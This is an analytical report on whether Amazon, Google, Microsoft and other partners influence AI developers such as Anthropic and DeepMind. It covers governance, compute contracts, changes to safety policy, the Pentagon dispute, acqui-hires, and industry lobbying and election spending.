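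*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board with seven seats shortly before the listing. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Holders of preferred shares had elected the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust could fill the other four seats but had left one vacant, so its directors made up only half of the six serving, and the chief executive could break a tie. Neither Amazon nor Google had a right to a seat.

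For years outsiders could not tell who could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Fried and Reiter later welcomed this "kill switch" as a protection for investors. loops found no such switch in the company's charter, which let shareholders convert the trust's special share only with the trust's consent, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. Because that agreement was private, outsiders could not tell whether Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares counted towards the majority needed to use the switch.

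The new structure gives power to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. The employees' Class E shares presumably exist partly to allow this. On his reading, the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust will run it after that.

This makes it harder for a partner to dismantle the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. But the trust's great advantage was that its members had no money at stake, whereas each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have, however, pledged to give most of their wealth away.

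Anthropic's employees also own shares. OpenAI's staff overcame their board in 2023 by threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Anthropic's staff may be able to overcome theirs by voting. A partner whose support keeps the share price high could influence how they vote.

### Sales through partners that compete

Many customers buy Claude through an account with Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and sends Anthropic the rest. These sales made up 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025. The share fell from 48 per cent in the first nine months of 2025 to 44 per cent in the same months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

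Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) cites a Reuters calculation that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales.

The fees may have risen faster than the sales. Bloomberg reported that the fees grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in those six months, or about $7.8 billion. The increase in fees alone would equal more than a third of those marketplace sales. Either the cloud companies were taking a much larger cut than in 2025, or the two fee figures cover different payments.

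Amazon and Google hold some of Anthropic's money because they collect payments from customers who buy through their clouds. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60 per cent of it, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. A dispute with either company could delay that cash, even where Anthropic had its own contract with the customer. Both companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms.

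If Anthropic lost a cloud partner, it could keep some of the sales made through that cloud. A bank that likes Claude, for example, could buy directly from Anthropic or use one of the other two clouds. Anthropic presents these partnerships as an advantage because they reach more buyers than it could easily reach alone. It has also become less reliant on its largest customers. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but none supplied more than 10 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

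Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships as the agency's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the investors' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

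Google can want Anthropic to prosper and still prefer that a particular customer buy Gemini, Google's own model. If the customer chooses Gemini, Google keeps all the profit. If the customer chooses Claude, Google may collect a fee and, as a shareholder, benefits from 13.4 per cent of what Anthropic earns. Anthropic must pay Google its minimum computing bill either way.

### Compute that Anthropic must pay for

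The minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Google by July 2033 grew in the weeks before the listing. It was $111.1 billion in a September draft of the prospectus, which *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) describes. It rose to about $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion in November. The commitment to Amazon, which runs until April 2036, stayed at $110 billion.

The November amendment lets Anthropic end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to remedy it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). An unwelcome request about a release date would not normally be a breach. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed bills with its customers, many of whom have no long-term contract and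 can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic would need help from the same companies it owed money to.

Anthropic relies on Google's technology more than its cloud contract with Google indicates. Beyond that contract, it expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional capacity on Google's TPU chips, which Google and others will deliver between 2028 and 2031. It also has about $161 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom, which helps Google design those chips.

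A threat by Amazon or Google to cut Anthropic off would not be very believable, because they own so much of the company. If a dispute reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its shares. Slow delivery of computing capacity is a more plausible form of pressure. Anthropic warns that cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon has also invested in OpenAI.

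Amazon and Google have promised Anthropic more money, subject to conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion, but this would fall by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the listing, which it did. Part of Google's money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if revenue falls short. A revenue target gives a developer a reason to release a model sooner.

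The need for money probably gives Anthropic little reason to defer to Amazon and Google at present. The company says it has historically exceeded the targets, and Mowshowitz estimated that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Biotechnology firms tended to give up more control when they were short of cash, and Anthropic no longer is. It was far poorer when it made its first agreements with Amazon and Google in 2023. If the partners ever obtained unusual rights over its decisions, those early contracts are the most likely to contain them.

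### Renting chips from Elon Musk

Anthropic also depends on a direct competitor, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, where it has few if any influential allies. SpaceX has absorbed xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay the AI business, now called SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based computing under terms that run into 2029. Once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month.

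The SpaceX agreements are much looser than those with Amazon and Google. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then withdraw computing worth $37 billion a year without breaking a contract, and use the chips to train its own models. It would have to replace a very large customer, but it would lose less than Amazon would by withdrawing, because Amazon's shares in Anthropic would also fall in value.

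Under the bargaining model, this arrangement gives Musk a more credible threat than either of Anthropic's big shareholders has. The notice period gives Anthropic some protection, and the same clause lets it leave if another supplier has capacity. Nobody has reported that Musk has asked for any change to Anthropic's models or policies.

### Revisions to the Responsible Scaling Policy

If Amazon or Google had changed Anthropic's approach to safety, the change would probably appear in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, days before it announced Amazon's first investment, though Google had already invested. The policy set out safety levels that required stronger protections as models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if those protections weren't ready.

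In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed one of those protections. Opus 4 was the first model it released under the third safety level, which requires strong defences against theft of the model's weights. The revised policy no longer required those defences to stop sophisticated insiders. Given the timing, Anthropic might have struggled to meet the older standard by the launch. Amazon and Google both gained from the launch because they sold the model from the first day, but Anthropic gained too, and no public record shows either partner asking for the change.

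Amazon and Google also affect what Anthropic can promise, because they run the data centres where Claude's weights are stored. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in late 2025 that the weights could be no more secure than the companies hosting them. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to withstand corporate spies, since that promise seemed to cover spies working for its own suppliers. If he was right, Anthropic's reliance on Amazon and Google had weakened a safety commitment without either company asking for this. The weakened commitment would be evidence of capture if internal documents showed that Anthropic had rewritten its security rules to suit them.

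Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

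The original promise was specific enough that a violation would have been clear, and dropping it helped everyone who profits from faster releases, including Amazon and Google. But competition explains the change better than pressure from either partner. OpenAI, whose main partner was Microsoft, had said in April 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Developers with different backers were thus loosening their promises for much the same reason. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic is willing in the prospectus to accept outside evaluators on its own, but not to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

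The February revision is therefore a fairly clear case of mission drift but a weak case of capture. Anthropic might reply that it wasn't drift either, because a pause that only handed the lead to less careful companies would not have served humanity. But the company knew about competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable because it would apply even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

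### The Pentagon's demand

In the week of that revision, Anthropic refused to give up two other limits. It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

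After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for firms connected with foreign adversaries. He also said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are both military contractors, so his statement, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between working for the Pentagon and doing business with Anthropic, in which they had invested billions.

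The formal designation was narrower, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. Until that became clear, the partners had a strong interest in a settlement. Reuters reported in early March that some investors were pressing Anthropic to calm the dispute and that Dario Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, but the report did not establish what Jassy wanted. Anthropic kept both limits.

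Its partners also kept investing. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought $5 billion more under one signed in April. Either partner could easily have delayed its deal to punish Anthropic for its refusal.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists that judgment as ending the California case. The other challenge, under a different procurement law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The California ruling did not decide the Washington case, and in October Axios still described the litigation as ongoing.

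The Pentagon was a large customer as well as a government department, so this is a documented case of Anthropic refusing a commercial partner's direct demand at serious risk to its business. It is strong evidence that Anthropic's commitments still restrain it in some areas. It is weaker evidence about Amazon and Google, because neither is known to have told Anthropic to give in. The refusal also had commercial benefits that delaying a profitable model would not. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store within days, and many of the researchers Anthropic wants to hire admired the decision.

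### Influence without votes

On one reading, these facts make capture unlikely. Amazon and Google can't elect a director, outvote the founders or remove the trustees. They compete with each other for Anthropic's business. Either would lose tens of billions of dollars if it seriously damaged the company, and neither cut off its funding when Anthropic defied the Pentagon.

The weakness of this argument is that shareholders seldom vote on the decisions that matter most for safety. Executives, not shareholders, decide when to launch a model and how long to test it. They know which companies supply their chips and bring in 44 per cent of their revenue, and a partner with no votes can still contact the chief executive directly.

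Amazon and Google may also have rights under confidential contracts. Two of the three partnerships in the FTC's study were Anthropic's, so there is a fair chance that Anthropic accepted some of the terms the staff reported without naming the companies, such as giving the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions.

The first reading better describes who governs Anthropic, while the second is more useful for identifying where Amazon and Google might influence it. Both companies easily meet the test's requirement for a channel of influence, and their commercial interests sometimes diverge from Anthropic's declared purpose. But no public evidence shows that either company has changed a safety decision in its favour. The most useful missing evidence would be records of launches that Amazon or Google wanted earlier than Anthropic did, including any that Anthropic refused to bring forward.

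### Shareholders with a price to watch

Since 19 November 2026 anyone has been able to buy Class A shares. According to the prospectus, the new owners "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders, provided the founders agree among themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that this arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns while leaving decisions about safety to a small group.

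Public investors can still affect executives through the share price. Anthropic must now publish results every quarter, so the cost of delaying a model could become visible within weeks. A falling price would make it harder to raise money by selling shares and would reduce the wealth of the employees whom the founders need to keep. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus already plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound more like a normal company. However, the document does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a change of tone in front of investors does not by itself mean that policy has changed.

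The listing also made it much easier for shareholders to sue over Anthropic's public benefit duties. In Delaware, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2 per cent of the shares to claim that directors have failed to balance profit with the company's other duties. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, that was about $19 billion of stock. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, which was about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Shareholders could use this right to defend the mission or to argue that the directors had given up too much profit.

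The listing also gave Amazon and Google a public market in which to sell their shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are nearly twice as many as the offering sold, so even a rumour that it planned to sell could lower the price. That threat is limited because a fall would also reduce the value of Amazon's own stake. Any shares it sold to unaffiliated buyers would generally gain votes, but those votes would count for little while the founders' Class F share existed. Once that share lapsed, public investors would control every general vote, while the trust would have its majority on the board.

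## What changed when the partner bought the developer or hired its staff?

Google owns all of DeepMind, so it can settle a disagreement with the laboratory by giving an order. DeepMind's founders foresaw this when they sold their London start-up in January 2014, and they tried to limit Google's power through the terms of the sale. *DeepMind and Google*, an article by the journalist Hal Hodson, puts the price at $600 million and reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran the company, spent much of 2013 negotiating. DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June 2026, quotes Hassabis in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as saying that the agreement also ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

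Google also promised an ethics board but never publicly named its members. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

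Google's interest best explains why the talks failed. It had paid for years of DeepMind's research and had an obvious reason to keep control of the results. Competition from ChatGPT was not the cause, because ChatGPT did not exist yet, and DeepMind's leaders had asked for the opposite outcome. Hassabis later told a biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, which would hold without anyone's goodwill, but had decided to build trust and keep a seat "at the table". He may have sincerely changed his mind, though he described the change only after he had lost the argument.

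### What Google's money bought

DeepMind gave up its independence and in return no longer had to raise funds. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and in the same year Google's group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. According to the news site Sifted, the laboratory could use its parent's money and hardware while pursuing speculative research in fields from robotics to protein folding. The protein research produced AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, for which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

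Google put little commercial pressure on DeepMind in those years, as far as outsiders can tell. People familiar with the episodes later said that Hassabis had turned down a joint venture with OpenAI around 2019. They also said he had surprised staff by not prioritizing a financial trading project that had reached exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock. OpenAI had no owner but soon had to sell access to its models to pay for computing, and for a while it was more commercial than DeepMind.

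### After ChatGPT

After ChatGPT went viral in late 2022, Hassabis said "This is war", according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Sifted presents the merger as a response to heavy spending by Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Competition explains the timing of the merger well, and Google could go ahead without anyone else's consent because it owned DeepMind. DeepMind lost much of its separateness, but its leader, Hassabis, gained staff and influence. He took charge of the combined laboratory and of Gemini, the models on which Google's response to ChatGPT depended.

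The laboratory also became more secretive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory could delay papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important, and that researchers had to convince more colleagues before they could publish. Competition is again the most likely reason, since OpenAI had already stopped explaining how it built its best models. Staff also said the laboratory was reluctant to release work that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Withholding such work would help Google sell Gemini, and it resembles the way drug companies leave trials with unwelcome results unpublished. Outsiders cannot tell how many papers the laboratory has held back for this reason.

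### The pledge against weapons

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) recounts that Google did not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles in response to the outcry. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google gave up its bid for a $10 billion military contract because of the principles, according to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). DeepMind and Hassabis also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

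*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) used an archived copy to show that the list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February. Hassabis and another senior executive gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for it. They added that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should win it. Under the new principles, Google would assess whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, but the timing is weak evidence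 of a motive.

The change had practical consequences in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, according to press reports that Turner quotes, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions and requires it to help adjust safety settings when the government asks.

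Turner had spent months trying to prevent such a deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal for binding limits and an internal review body, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they had not given him an assessment when Google signed. He was describing a campaign he had lost, and he admits that readers cannot check his account of private conversations. He also reports, in Google's favour, that it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources.

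This reversal comes closer to passing the five-part test for capture than anything else in DeepMind's history. By Hassabis's account, DeepMind had recorded its objection to military work in the sale agreement. Google had a commercial interest in government contracts, and since 2021 it and Amazon had shared one worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to Israel. As the owner, Google could decide how to use DeepMind's models, and its policy changed in a way that suited the government customers it wanted.

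It is unclear what an independent DeepMind would have done. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024 and also signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic kept its limits, so competition did not force every developer to drop theirs. Hassabis has defended the new policy by saying that the world has become more dangerous and that democratic values may not prevail. If he believes this, as he may well, his own views and Google's interest both favored the change. Google's interest probably accounts for an appreciable part of the change, but proving it would take internal records from before February 2025.

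### Leaders and staff in 2026

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in California, took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

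Weak results are the most obvious reason for the reorganisation. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and several leading researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis said he wanted time to concentrate on the big picture. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure the same day. He suggested that outside Google he might make decisions that were not in a company's "purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean was describing his own plans, but his remark fits the view that a listed parent limits its scientists' choices.

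More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the Pentagon deal. The letter had no visible effect on the contract, whereas protests in 2018 had ended an earlier contract. Some employees resigned, including Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids. Biddle (2026) interviewed her for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

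Others are trying to form a union. Google declined to recognise one voluntarily, and on 12 November two British unions asked a government arbitration committee to order a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December organisers expected a vote soon, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that they want a contractual right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. If they win it, staff will have a formal protection that the founders never secured in their negotiations, though Google could still assign the work to people outside the union.

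### Hiring a team without buying the company

A large company can also hire a developer's staff without buying the developer. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's co-founders, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Inflection was a public benefit corporation that aimed to create "a personal AI for everyone". Its free chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a friendly companion. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit.

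In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all their colleagues at Inflection. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described the arrangements in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and paid the company and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased Inflection's credit and agreed to lend back some engineers during a transition. The CMA redacted the sums, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* values the deal at $650 million.

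Press reports at the time said Inflection's investors would get back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in. The company survived under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Two months later, it also had a new management team. Pi stayed online, but in August 2024 Inflection said it would limit how many messages free users could send because it was short of computing power. Microsoft told the CMA that it had never wanted Pi because it already had its own chatbot.

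The CMA cleared the deal but concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. It reasoned that such technology quickly becomes obsolete without the people who know how to improve it. Inflection still owned everything it had invented, but it had lost the team pursuing its stated aim.

Microsoft's interest explains why it made the offer, but not why Inflection's leaders accepted it. Pi had few users and had not sustained growth in their number. The CMA found that Inflection would have struggled to win customers from its competitors. Suleyman and Simonyan could continue their work with far more money at Microsoft, where they became chief executive and chief scientist of its AI division. Their own ambitions and Inflection's weak prospects therefore look at least as important as pressure from Microsoft. However, Hoffman sat on the boards of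 both companies, so it would be useful to see the minutes of Inflection's discussions.

Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, a start-up that made software for programmers. It paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of the researchers to work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI had planned to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, but the purchase fell through, reportedly in part because OpenAI did not want Microsoft to gain access to Windsurf's technology under their partnership.

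Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees stayed behind, and many received no payout from Google's deal. A few days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the business and promised all the remaining staff a share of the proceeds. Windsurf had no declared public purpose, so the deal is not evidence of capture, but it shows that a buyer can take the few people it considers indispensable and leave the rest of the company to find another buyer.

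### Is partial dependence safer than ownership?

The Pentagon's demands of 2026 allow a rough comparison between developers that depend on partners and one that is owned by its parent company. Anthropic, which depends on several large partners but makes its own decisions, refused the demands. OpenAI, in a similar position, agreed to a deal that it said protected the same limits. At Google, the parent company signed, and DeepMind's leaders had no known power to stop it. Partial dependence therefore left the decision with the developer. Anthropic's refusal is an exception to Lévesque's conclusion that the leading AI companies all follow the market in the end.

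Having several partners helps preserve this freedom. In its review of Google's partnership with Anthropic, the CMA found that Google could not materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA relied particularly on the fact that Anthropic's computing and distribution agreements were not exclusive. A subsidiary has no such alternatives to its owner. The owner also doesn't need the credible threat that a partner needs in the bargaining model, because it can replace the people who decide how much the developer's purpose matters.

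Ownership was probably better for DeepMind's science, at least until 2022, because a developer that had to raise money every year would have struggled to spend so long on research with little to sell. But that freedom depended on Google's security, and it shrank once ChatGPT threatened Google's search business. A developer whose purpose requires long, unprofitable research may therefore do well under a patient owner. If its purpose is mainly to keep promises about what it won't do, it is safer with several partners, none of which can give it orders.

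Even that protection depends on the staff staying. Inflection's public benefit status could not make anyone stay, and Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's employees in 2023 overcame a nonprofit board that formally answered to no investor. Founders who sell have the most bargaining power before they sign. DeepMind's founders could have made a legally separate structure a condition of selling to Google in 2014, but by the time the talks ended in 2021 they could withhold only their own labour.

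## Are AI companies capturing their regulators?

Governments can restrain both AI developers and their commercial partners. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, and a law requiring six weeks of outside testing would protect a developer from a partner that wanted the model within three weeks. But developers and partners both lobby these authorities. If they captured them, a developer's own board would be the main defence left against a partner's pressure.

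AI companies clearly have a lot of influence over policy. There is much less evidence that they have turned any particular rule away from the public interest, partly because the United States has enacted so few rules on advanced AI.

### Interviews, news articles and public comments

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional aide, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

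| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---:|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting sympathetic researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
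| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |

AI companies can set the policy agenda through voluntary promises. Some experts feared that company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would become the starting point for legislation. The former congressional aide compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

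Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

The researchers showed every expert the same table, which probably prompted some of the answers, and they did not choose the experts at random. The interviews also took place before the industry's heavy spending on the 2026 elections.

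*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studied news coverage. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery and "ethics washing". They applied the list to 100 articles, 25 from a set they had collected themselves and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

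The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers had collected but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry jobs, appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. The results also depended on the readers' judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. At first they recorded exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35, and they settled their differences by discussion.

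The list is also much broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. One of the most frequent mechanisms was disregarding existing laws, but a company can defy the authorities by breaking copyright law without taking control of them. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected regulation. The expert interviews cannot show this either. To show an effect, researchers would have to follow particular rules from first draft to enactment and work out which changes officials would have made anyway.

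A more recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined one formal channel of influence, the comments that anyone may send to American agencies. It collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material.

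This is evidence against one form of capture. But the study did not cover private meetings, and a comment can influence an agency without citing anything. Tran and colleagues review research on other subjects, which has found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules.

### An Amazon veteran at the competition regulator

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews AI partnerships, is an example of the revolving door between industry and regulators. In January 2025 the government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair with an interim one, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business.

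The CMA decided in the autumn of 2024 not to pursue Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, so Gurr's arrival in January 2025 cannot explain those decisions. It ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025, about six weeks after he arrived and more than a year after the review began. The CMA reasoned that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, which fits the public evidence. Drafts from before his arrival would show whether the staff had already reached that view.

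### Lobbying and election spending

Companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the American federal government. The filings for 2026 show that AI developers' spending is growing rapidly, though older technology companies still spend more.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
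| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |

The half-year figures come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic had nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent the most of any large technology company that quarter. These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, so much of what Google, Microsoft and Meta spend may have little to do with AI.

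AI companies spend very little on lobbying for their size. Anthropic spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $4,600 of revenue in the first half of the year.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to allied groups before the midterm elections of November 2026. Some of the money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, and some went to groups that do not reveal their donors. The total is about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

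The donors had different aims. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The combined total therefore overstates the pressure in any one direction. But the money can also influence politicians whom no super PAC has attacked. A legislator who sees a colleague lose an election over an AI bill may decide not to write one, and voting records would not show that decision.

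### The ban on state AI laws

The industry lost one of its most important contests in 2025, over whether states could regulate AI. In March, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Lobbyists for several of the largest technology companies supported the ban, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that advocates of the ban said the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

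The industry's money and access did not give it control of Congress on this question. But it faced unusually strong opponents, including Republican governors and state attorneys general defending their own powers. Few AI bills will provoke such well-organised resistance.

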